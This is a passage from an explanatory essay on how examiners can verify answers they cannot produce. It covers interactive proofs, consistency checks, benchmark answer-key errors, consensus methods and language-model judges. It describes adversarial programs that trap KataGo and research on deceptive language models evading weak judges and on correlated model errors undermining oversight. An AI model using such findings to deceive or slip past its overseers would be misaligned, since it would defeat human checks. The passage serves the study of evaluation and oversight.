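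Later experiments varied the lecturer's manner and the amount of content separately. Abrami, Leventhal and Perry (1982) reviewed them in *Educational Seduction* and found that an expressive manner had a large effect on ratings and a small one on test scores, whereas the amount of content affected test scores more than ratings.

When a real course has many sections taught by different teachers, and all the students sit the same exam, researchers can test whether the sections with the highest-rated teachers get the best results. In *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (1981), Cohen combined such studies and found an average correlation of 0.43 between overall ratings of the teacher and exam performance. Many universities took this as good evidence that ratings reflect learning.

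Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) reanalysed that evidence in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* and added newer studies. They found that the high correlations came mostly from small studies, while large studies showed little or no relationship. When a study compares only five sections, correlations of 0.5 in either direction are common even if ratings and learning are unrelated. If researchers publish striking positive results more often than others, the average will be too high. After allowing for this, Uttl and colleagues found no significant correlation. This is a strong reason to distrust Cohen's figure, but it does not prove that students cannot recognise good teaching, because teachers who share a syllabus and an exam may differ too little in their effect on scores for any measure to detect.

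In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) followed students at the US Air Force Academy beyond the first exam. The Academy assigns students to sections of its core courses at random, so popular teachers cannot attract the best students, and it requires students to take later courses that build on the earlier ones. In introductory calculus, teachers whose students did well in that course tended to get better ratings. But students of better-rated teachers tended to do worse in the later courses. Students of more experienced and better-qualified teachers tended to do worse in the first course and better in the later ones.

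One likely explanation is that some teachers prepared students narrowly for the exam while others gave them a better grasp of calculus. If so, the students rewarded the teachers who helped them get correct answers on the exam over those who helped them understand. They could not have known this when they filled in the forms, because the evidence came from courses they had not yet taken.

An experiment in introductory physics at Harvard suggests that students also misjudge their learning within a single class. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly assigned students to a polished lecture or to a class on the same material in which they first tried the problems themselves in small groups. The groups swapped for a second topic. Students scored higher on a test after the active class but felt they had learned more from the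 lecture. The researchers suggest that students took the effort of the active class as a sign of poor learning, and that the smooth lecture made the physics seem easier than it was.

Defenders of student ratings reply that these studies test whether ratings track learning, which ratings need not do. Marsh (1984), in *Students' Evaluations of University Teaching*, argues that teaching has several dimensions, and that ratings of them are reliable and reasonably valid when the questionnaire is well designed. Linse (2017), in *Interpreting and using student ratings data*, describes ratings as information about students' perceptions, not as measurements of learning. Students need not know physics to report whether a teacher arrives prepared, answers questions and returns work on time. This is a good defence of asking specific questions about things students can observe. It does not justify promoting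 a teacher on the assumption that a high overall score shows more learning, and it gives even less reason to trust students' ratings of how well a teacher knows the subject.

### The cues that stand in for knowledge

Judges who cannot assess an answer usually rely on features they can assess, and fluency is one of the most important. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013) showed people one of two short videos explaining why calico cats are almost always female. The script was the same, but in one video the speaker stood upright and spoke fluently, and in the other she hunched over her notes and hesitated. Viewers of the fluent version expected to remember much more than viewers of the hesitant one did, but the two groups remembered about the same amount.

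Confidence also makes a speaker more credible until somebody finds a mistake. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues had people assess witnesses who were either certain of everything they said or certain of one statement and unsure of another. At first, people found the witness who was always certain more credible. When they learned that the second statement was false, they preferred the witness who had been unsure of it. A judge can therefore learn whether a speaker's confidence means anything by checking even one claim, but has only that confidence to go by if they can't check any.

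The third cue is agreement with the judge's own view, and Dunning's explanation of why the perfect script was underrated depends on it. This cue works well when the judge is usually right about the subject, but badly when the person judged knows more, because that person's most valuable answers are the ones the judge disagrees with.

All three cues can be reasonable evidence. A student who has not studied a topic will usually hesitate when asked to explain it, so fluency helps a teacher tell who has done the reading. Fluency fails as a cue when people can acquire it without the knowledge, because its likelihood ratio then falls towards 1. In 1973, faking it took an actor, a coach and a prepared talk, which few impostors had. Language models now produce fluent and confident text on almost any subject, so people who judge AI answers by these cues face the same problem far more often.

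## How can an examiner test someone on problems the examiner cannot solve?

Someone who claims to tell two colas apart by taste can prove it to an examiner who cannot. The examiner tosses a coin out of sight, pours one cola or the other depending on the result, asks which it is, and repeats this 20 times. A taster who is guessing has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of getting all 20 right, and about a one in 50,000 chance of getting at least 19 right.

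An examiner who can't tell two colas apart can still test whether a taster can, by tossing a coin to decide which cola goes in which glass and recording the result as the answer key. The taster's confidence doesn't affect the score. But if one cola is colder than the other, a taster with no palate could pass by noticing the temperature. Twenty correct replies show that the taster can tell the two glasses apart, but they don't show how.

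### Proving that two networks differ

A similar test can prove a mathematical claim. A network is a set of labelled points, some of them joined by links. Two networks are the same if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. For example, six points could form a single ring or two separate triangles. Both networks have six links, and every point has two neighbours, but no relabelling turns the ring into the triangles. This is easy to see with six points, but with thousands, an examiner may be unable to tell whether two lists of links describe the same network.

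Suppose that a solver says two large networks differ. The examiner can test the claim as follows:

1. The examiner secretly picks one of the networks by tossing a coin.
2. The examiner shuffles its labels at random and gives the solver the shuffled copy.
3. The solver says which network the copy came from.
4. They repeat this with a new toss and a new shuffle each time.

If the networks differ, a sufficiently powerful solver will always be right. If they are the same, their shuffled copies cannot be told apart, so any solver can only guess which one was copied. After 20 correct replies, the examiner can therefore accept that the networks differ, without learning what the difference is. Wrong replies are harder to interpret, because the networks may be the same or the solver may be too weak. If the networks are the same, a capable solver can prove it by giving the relabelling that turns one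 into the other, which the examiner checks link by link.

Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. An honest and capable solver must be able to convince the examiner of a true claim, and no solver, however clever or dishonest, can have more than a small chance of convincing the examiner of a false one. The examiner must keep the coin tosses secret in this test, though researchers have shown how to convert such tests into ones where the solver sees every toss.

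The test verifies the claim but provides little evidence of understanding, since the solver might have tried every possible relabelling. Cryptographers define precisely what it means for a proof to show that a solver knows something, such as a password. Roughly, the solver knows the password if another program could recover it by using the solver. By that standard, a phone counts as knowing the passwords stored on it, so this kind of knowledge falls far short of understanding.

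### Checking an answer without working it out

In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). A solver claims that A × B is C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The 51 is wrong, because 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 is 50.

Instead of multiplying A by B, the examiner picks a pair r of random zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result. If C is right, this must equal C × r. To multiply a matrix by a pair, the examiner multiplies each row by the pair, number by number, and adds. For example, the row (5, 6) and the pair (1, 1) give 5 + 6 = 11. The examiner might pick any of four pairs:

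| r | B × r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

The check finds this error half the time, and it does at least as well on any wrong product of any size. To see why, suppose that one entry of C is wrong, and hold every number in r constant except the one that multiplies that entry. Changing this number from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides in that row, so at least one of the two values must give a nonzero difference and expose the error.

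Twenty independent checks miss a wrong matrix product less than once in a million times. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the usual method takes a billion multiplications, while 20 checks take at most 60 million.

Freivalds' check puts an upper limit on q, the share of wrong answers an examiner misses. The limit holds for every solver, including one trying to cheat, as long as the solver commits to its answer before seeing the random vector r. The examiner can therefore verify each matrix product separately without knowing how reliable the solver is.

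Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such checks in the late 1980s. Their program checker tests a program's answer to one question, and may ask the program other questions as it does so. It must meet two conditions:

- if the program is right about every question, the checker almost always accepts the answer;
- if this answer is wrong, the checker almost always reports a fault.

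If the answer is right but the program makes mistakes on other inputs, the checker may either accept or reject the answer. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to do less work than solving the problem takes, so that it could not be a second program for the same task, perhaps with the same bug.

A checker can test a program that decides whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. If the program answers that G and H differ, the checker gives it G and a shuffled copy of either G or H, chosen by coin toss. A correct program will answer "same" if the copy is of G and "different" if it is of H. If G and H are really the same, the copy could equally have come from either, so each round exposes the program with probability one half. If the program answers that G and H are the same, the checker uses it to build a relabelling that turns G into H, one point at a time, then checks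 that the links match. The checker only asks the program to compare networks, so a correct program will pass.

Blum and Kannan generally assumed that a program's answer to a question does not depend on earlier questions, which is not true of a language model that remembers the conversation. The network checks would still work, because they catch false claims even from a solver that adapts its answers to earlier questions.

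### How much can a limited examiner verify?

An examiner can verify far more than networks and matrix products. Suppose that a solver claims to have added up the values of

g(x, y) = x + 3y + 2xy

over all four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the total is 10, but the solver says 11. The examiner asks for the total with x left open. The true answer is g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 4x + 3, which gives 3 when x is 0 and 7 when x is 1. These add up to 10, so to defend 11 the solver must give a different line, such as 5x + 3.

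The examiner now picks x at random from a large range and gets, for example, 7. The false line gives 38 and the true one 31, so the solver has to claim that g(7, 0) and g(7, 1) add up to 38. When the examiner asks for g(7, y), the solver cannot give the true answer, 7 + 17y, because that would make the sum 31. It might give 7 + 24y instead. The examiner picks y at random, say 5, and calculates g(7, 5) directly. The result is 92, but the solver's line gives 127, so the examiner knows the solver lied.

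Two different lines cross at most once, so at each step the liar escapes detection only if the examiner picks the crossing point. With 50 variables instead of two, the sum has more than a thousand trillion terms, but the examiner asks only 50 questions and does one calculation at the end. If the examiner draws each number from a million possibilities, and g is again a formula in which no variable is squared, the liar's chance of escaping detection is at most 50 in a million.

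Around 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan used this method to build interactive proofs for a large class of problems, and Adi Shamir extended it to prove that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP contains the problems whose answers an examiner who can make random choices can verify in a modest amount of time by questioning an untrusted solver. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Here "modest" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One problem in PSPACE is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In principle, an examiner who could never work out the answer could still verify it.

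The theorem protects the examiner against a false claim from a solver with any amount of computing power. But for a true claim to succeed, the solver must be able to answer the examiner's questions, and the theorem allows it unlimited time to do so. Some of these questions, like the one about x = 7, are about numbers that correspond to no position in the game. A program that played perfect Hex might be unable to answer them, and the examiner would then refuse credit for a correct claim. The problem must also have an exact mathematical definition, which "Is this the right diagnosis?" does not. (Proposals for debate between AI systems try to extend an examiner's reach by adding a second solver.)

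### Testing a judge without labelled answers

De Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, adapts interactive proofs to less exact problems. Developers often use one language model to judge another's output, but some languages and specialities have too few labelled answers to show whether the judging model is a good judge. De Wynter's "No-Data Algorithm" is meant to show whether a judge knows the right labels when the examiner has none.

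The examiner needs a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria such as "the response must be in West Frisian". The algorithm assumes that the right label follows from these criteria by some rule, for example that a response is acceptable only if it meets all of them. The AI judge goes through several rounds for each item. In each round, it produces a similar item and a label. After the judge has committed to its item, a verifier chooses one of two challenges at random. One tests whether the parts of the original have counterparts in the new item that meet the same criteria, and the other tests whether the two items get the same results on the whole rubric.

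De Wynter's guarantee gives a judge that doesn't know the labels a (1/4)ʳ chance of getting through r rounds undetected, or about 1.6% for the three rounds in the experiments. The figure depends on how well the judge can cheat. If it could always prepare an item that would pass one of the two challenges, it would have a 50% chance of surviving each round and a 12.5% chance of getting through all three.

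The success rate, the share of items on which the judge passed, fell sharply when the judge could not do the task. GPT-4.1 judged chatbot responses in West Frisian that four native speakers had also labelled. Its success rate was about 87% on a task it could judge, where it labelled 76% of the responses correctly, and about 1% on a task it could not judge, where its accuracy was close to chance.

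A high success rate is harder to interpret. De Wynter also tested a decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, on strings of zeros and ones. It passed every challenge on the rubric it had learned, but it labelled only 62% of the strings correctly, when guessing would give 50%. De Wynter interprets high success with low accuracy as a sign of an uninformed judge, but an examiner without the correct labels would see only the perfect success rate.

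De Wynter states that the results are only as good as the rubric. The rubric supplies the knowledge that the examiner lacks, as a mark scheme does, so if it omits something important, a judge can pass every challenge and still be wrong. In the West Frisian experiment, de Wynter also used labelled examples to choose the models' prompts, so the method was not entirely free of labelled data.

### Verdicts that cannot both be right

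An examiner who doesn't know the right answers can still check whether the answers given contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person. Leela gives each position a value from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Few people could say whether 0.3 is right for a given position, but anyone who knows the rules can see that some pairs of positions must have the same value. For example, if a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who should win.

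The table shows how often Leela's values for two equivalent positions differed by more than a given amount.

| Rule | Pairs tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns changes nothing | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's own best move changes nothing | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move changes nothing | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
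| Swapping the two sides' positions changes nothing | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but sometimes serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black, but its estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% once Black made it. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of only three to seven. Deliberately searching for positions that cause contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

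If two values that should be equal differ by 0.5, at least one of them is wrong by 0.25 or more. Likewise, if a solver contradicts itself on 10% of pairs of questions, at least 5% of its answers are wrong. This calculation gives a minimum error rate but no maximum, because a consistent solver can be as wrong as the astrologer. For example, a chess program that gave every position the value 0 would pass all four tests. A forecaster who gave every event a 50% chance would never contradict themselves about whether an event would happen.

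Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts, which nobody can mark until the events happen. On 10.9% of questions, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to more than 120% or less than 80%. When the researchers told it to consider both versions of the question before answering, the rate fell to 2.9%. But its strong violations of Bayes' rule, which connects the probabilities of two events, rose from 58.8% of cases to 68.6%. Passing one test after being prompted in this way is therefore weak evidence of consistency in general. GPT-4 is an old model and these rates are little guide to current ones, but the method is still in use. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), for example, analyses the geometric stability of language models' evaluations of chess positions.

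Freivalds' check is also a test of consistency, yet it proves an answer is right, because only the true product satisfies the equation for every r. Many wrong evaluations of chess satisfy the four rules in the table. Only the true values would satisfy a stronger set of rules, in which a finished game has the value of its result and any other position has the value of the best move available. But a program could break these rules at one position near the end of a game and so be wrong about many earlier positions, and random checks would almost never find that one position. In the interactive proof about sums, by contrast, a false line differs from the true one at every number except possibly one, so almost any random choice exposes it.

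### Outcomes anyone can read

An examiner who cannot solve a problem can sometimes check an answer by observing the outcome. Anyone in Santa Fe in 2130 will be able to check the eclipse prediction in Goldman's example. An inventor whose battery runs a lamp for a month has shown that it works, even if his theory of electricity is wrong. A spectator who could not choose a good move in a game can still see who won.

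In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and many people now regard move 37 as brilliant. The win alone is not good evidence that the move was brilliant, because more than 170 moves followed and AlphaGo could have won in spite of it. To test the move itself, strong players or programs would have to play on from that position many times, sometimes with move 37 and sometimes with a different move.

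AlphaGo won the match 4–1. If it and its opponent had been equally strong, AlphaGo would have won at least four of the five games about 19% of the time, so the match alone didn't establish which was stronger. The evidence since then is much better. According to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026), no professional now expects to beat a Go program on even terms.

Results in even games do not show what will happen in games with a handicap. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo 2–1 after starting each game with a two-stone advantage. Chosun Online reports that Shin had put his chances at about 10%. If that were his true chance in each game, he would win at least two of three only about 3% of the time, so he had probably underestimated himself. Shin still said he could not be confident of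 beating KataGo consistently with that handicap.

### Weak opponents that beat KataGo

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, to find weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. The adversary repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's neural network to predict its replies. Eventually it learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the stones.

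The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a measure of how much the program searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at this setting is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet amateurs beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from its games and used it to beat a leading KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

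KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which an opponent was setting this trap. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but began winning again after it was trained further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair and two others. One alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker, for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. The table also includes a result from *Beyond the Board* (2024) for the December 2023 network with more search.

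| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on trap positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with further trap positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
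| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every repaired program in the table remained vulnerable to some version of the trap, but the rows don't show which repair was best because they involve different adversaries with different amounts of training. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes the two types. In tests based on 24 of the original adversary's games, it reduced the attack's chance of success from 70% to 24%. However, Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack is fairly easy, and that an adversary trained against the repaired program is a harder test.

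KataGo's ordinary wins are still excellent evidence that it will beat a human opponent who plays normally. People had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before them. But a long record is evidence of a low error rate only in situations like those it covers, and an adversary looks for different ones. An examiner who can't play Go couldn't find the weakness by studying the board, but could have someone train an adversary and then count its wins. If the adversary failed, the examiner would know only that this search had found nothing.

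The trap is also evidence about understanding, because it works like a "what if it were different" question. The rule for capturing stones is the same whether they form a ring or a line. Tseng and colleagues report that people can easily explain to novices how to defend against the trap, and that variants that look similar to people still beat the retrained programs. This suggests that KataGo had not grasped a general fact about capture that amateurs learn. Its skill elsewhere may still reflect a real understanding of other parts of the game, since people who understand a subject have blind spots too.

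For small enough Go positions, an examiner can check a solution directly instead of relying on wins. In a life-and-death problem, a player must work out whether a particular group of stones can be saved or captured. A solver can answer with a solution tree, which gives a winning reply to every move the opponent might make. Anyone who knows the rules can check the tree, just as a computer can check a formal proof without knowing how anyone found it. A tree for a whole game would be far too large to write down, but *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems that programs have solved on a full-sized board by concentrating on the area that affects the group's survival.

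## Can agreement or a machine's verdict replace the answer key?

Few questions come with anything as convenient as a solution tree. For most hard questions, somebody still has to write an answer key, and many of these keys are wrong when the questions are near the limit of what the people writing them can do.

### Mistakes in the key

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, produces FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems with definite answers that a computer can mark. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and when Epoch AI conducted second reviews of a random sample, it found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports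 that, after people checked the set, Epoch AI corrected 135 of 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all. If the earlier sample was typical, the second reviewers had found only about one in eight of the flawed problems in it.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the corrections raised all the models' scores but left their ranking much the same. Models had scored lower on the old version than they deserved. If every error had changed the answer, a perfect solver would have scored 58% on that version.

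Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions by academics in dozens of subjects, has a similar problem, partly because of how its organisers chose the questions. They tried each question on leading language models and rejected it if the models answered correctly (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). This removes easy questions but keeps those with a wrong key, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong. As an invented example, suppose academics submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key. If models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly and never match a wrong key, 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones remain, which raises the error rate from 5% to 21%.

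Human review was supposed to catch such errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, concluded that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published evidence. The exam's organisers then ran their own checks and put the error rate at 18%.

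*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the whole exam. The auditors accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689, more than a quarter of the total. Some repairs changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores. One faulty question was about a technique in which one language model drafts text and another decides which words to accept. It asked for the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. The answer key gave a rate below 1, on the grounds that there are small numerical differences in how the hardware runs them. The auditors changed this to exactly 1, the theoretical value.

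For the mathematics and biology questions that failed the first check, the auditors could usually tell whether the answer was right, and more than a third of the answers were wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they remained uncertain about roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers, even though they were experts and had worked solutions in front of them.

Most models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam. On questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%. But these gains don't independently prove that the revisions were right, because the auditors had models attempt each question eight times and used the results as evidence. If several models made the same mistake, the auditors could have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and scores would still have risen. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk. Zhai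 and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than its rivals.

### Competence from agreement alone

Anthropologists have long worked without an answer key, since they ask people about cultures they do not know themselves. In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder showed how to estimate what each person knows from how often people's answers agree.

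They assume that solver i knows the answer to a question with probability Dᵢ, called the solver's competence, and otherwise guesses at random among L options. Two solvers both know the answer with probability DᵢDⱼ, and then they certainly match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and a random guess matches the other's answer with probability 1/L. So

P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

The evaluator can observe how often two solvers match, and rearranging the formula gives the product of their competences:

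DᵢDⱼ = (L × P(match) − 1) ÷ (L − 1)

This product is their agreement, corrected for lucky guesses. Suppose that A, B and C answer many questions with four options each:

| Pair | Matching answers | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 79% | 0.72 |
| A and C | 72.25% | 0.63 |
| B and C | 67% | 0.56 |

The evaluator can now calculate how much each solver knows without knowing any of the answers. Multiplying the first two corrected agreements and dividing by the third gives the square of A's competence, 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, so A's competence is 0.9. B's is then 0.72 ÷ 0.9 = 0.8, and C's is 0.63 ÷ 0.9 = 0.7.

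The competences also help to reconstruct the key, because they show how much weight to give each vote. If A chooses one option and B and C both choose another, and all four options were equally likely beforehand, B and C are right with probability 82%. If B and C each had a competence of only 0.5, A's answer would be the most likely to be right, with a probability of 58%.

The method rests on three assumptions. Each question must have one right answer for everybody, each solver must be equally competent on every question, and the solvers must not influence one another or share a source of error. Romney and colleagues wanted to find out what a culture believes, such as which illnesses people in Guatemala consider contagious, so the shared answer was right by definition. Agreement among astrologers does not make a horoscope right, but the method would give well-trained astrologers high competence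 scores too.

A related method by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene (1979) drops the assumption that a solver who does not know the answer is equally likely to guess any of the options. They wanted to combine doctors' assessments of patients, where that assumption can fail because some doctors often call healthy people ill but rarely miss an illness. Their procedure starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's. It uses these to estimate how often each doctor makes each kind of mistake, revises the answers using the estimates, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The method still requires the doctors' mistakes to be independent of one another among patients with the same true condition. If most doctors do worse than chance, the procedure can end up labelling ill patients healthy and healthy patients ill.

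### When solvers share a mistake

This calculation would fail for Goldman's disciples, who believe whatever their leader believes. Suppose that A is as competent as before, but B and C learned from the same faulty source. They get the same 60% of questions right and give the same wrong answers to the other 40%. B and C match every time, so their corrected agreement is 1. A matches each of them on 56.5% of questions, which gives a corrected agreement of 0.42. The formula then gives B and C a competence of 1.0 and A, by far the best of the three, a competence of 0.42. The reconstructed key consists of B and C's answers, so 40% of it is wrong.

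An evaluator with only three solvers cannot notice this, because three competences can always explain three agreements unless one of the competences comes out above 1. A fourth solver, E, makes a check possible. The agreement of A and B times the agreement of C and E should equal the product of all four competences, and so should the agreement of B and C times the agreement of A and E. If E is independent and has a competence of 0.8, the first result is about 0.16 and the second is 0.72, so something is wrong. But if all four solvers had learned the same mistakes, the two results could still match exactly.

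Language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option test, wrong answers chosen at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

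Some of this overlap may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can attract even people who answer independently. Either way, an evaluator counting votes would see a consensus on the wrong answer. Agreement among ten models may be little better evidence than agreement among two. The extra models probably add even less as models improve, which is also when evaluators are least able to check their answers.

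### Answers more popular than expected

If most solvers make the same mistake, a majority vote will repeat it. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way round this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). They ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how other people will answer. Then they choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

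One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 65% would say yes if it were not. Everyone knows these two percentages, but most people are unsure which case they are in, so their predictions of the yes vote fall between 65% and 90%. Because Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual yes vote is 65%, which is lower than people predicted. "Yes" still wins the vote, but "no" is surprisingly popular, and it is correct.

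In experiments on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the "surprisingly popular" method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It requires that votes divide differently depending on which answer is correct, and that people can roughly predict those divisions. For example, people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania also know why others choose Philadelphia. If nobody has evidence that distinguishes a true theorem from a false one, the votes will look the same in both cases, and an answer that gets more votes than people predicted will be no more likely to be correct.

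Peer prediction applies a similar idea to rewards. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published a method in 2005 that rewards each person according to how well their report helps to predict somebody else's. Under certain conditions, honesty is then a good strategy if others are honest too. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts this to language models, scoring an answer without a key by how much it helps a small model predict other models' answers. When the models under test were trying to deceive, ordinary model judges did worse than guessing if the deceivers were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

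This is encouraging for an evaluator who fears that a stronger solver is lying, because separate liars tend to invent different things. The method has more trouble with honest mistakes that solvers share. In the earlier example, B's answers predict C's perfectly, so both would earn high scores for their errors as well as their knowledge. Like consensus theory, peer prediction measures whether solvers have information in common, and the evaluator needs some other reason to think that the shared information is about the world.

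### Model judges with and without the key

Developers who let one language model judge another skip these calculations. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how well this works on a subject where they could compute every answer. They had 755 questions about experimental solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a certain type is, and a database of 45,441 devices from the literature. Six systems built on the same model, Qwen3-14B, answered each question. One could query the database, four searched the text of papers, and one looked nothing up. Three models judged the answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted.

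| Judge | With the key | Without the key | Without the key, answers from the database only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1% | 11.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3% | 45.7% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% | 58.0% | 72.3% |

With the key, Claude only had to compare two answers, and it agreed with the truth almost perfectly. Without the key, it also rejected 31% of the right answers. Giving it the passages the systems had retrieved barely helped, because eight passages cannot confirm a median taken over hundreds of devices. On the database answers, seeing the queries and their results let Claude check part of the working, which reduced the share of errors it accepted, but only to 26%. For example, it noticed that a query had calculated a mean instead of a median.

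The database answers were the most accurate, with 52.6% correct, but their errors were the hardest for Claude to detect. This may be because a wrong median from a real query looks much like a right one, while a system without the data often gives a visibly poor answer. Without the key, both Qwen judges gave the highest rating to the system that looked nothing up, which was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-14B had written those answers itself and may have accepted them because they matched false information it had learned. But Qwen3-8B accepted even more of them, so both judges may have lacked the knowledge to reject them.

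An evaluator might hope to measure a judge's error rates on questions with a key and correct for them elsewhere. If the judge accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, and reports an accuracy of r, then

true accuracy = (r − f) ÷ (1 − f − m)

Without the key, Claude marked 23.0% of the answers from all six systems correct. With f = 11.1% and m = 30.7%, the formula gives 20.4%. This matches the true accuracy, as it must, because the rates were measured on the same answers. For the database system alone, Claude marked 66.4% correct. The same rates then give 95%, but the true accuracy was 52.6%. A judge's error rates depend on which solver wrote the answers, so rates measured on one solver can be badly wrong for another.

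### Answers to unsolved questions

This matters most when no answer key exists. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about three million, kept those that were at least two years old and had attracted interest, and used models and people to remove unclear or easy ones. Most of the 500 are about science and mathematics, but some are about history or half-remembered science-fiction books.

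Several models attempted the questions, and other model calls screened the answers in three stages. In the first, a model inferred the question from the answer and compared it with the real one. The second stage checked for errors of fact and logic, and the third checked whether the answer was correct and complete. Each stage ran three times, and a single rejection failed the answer.

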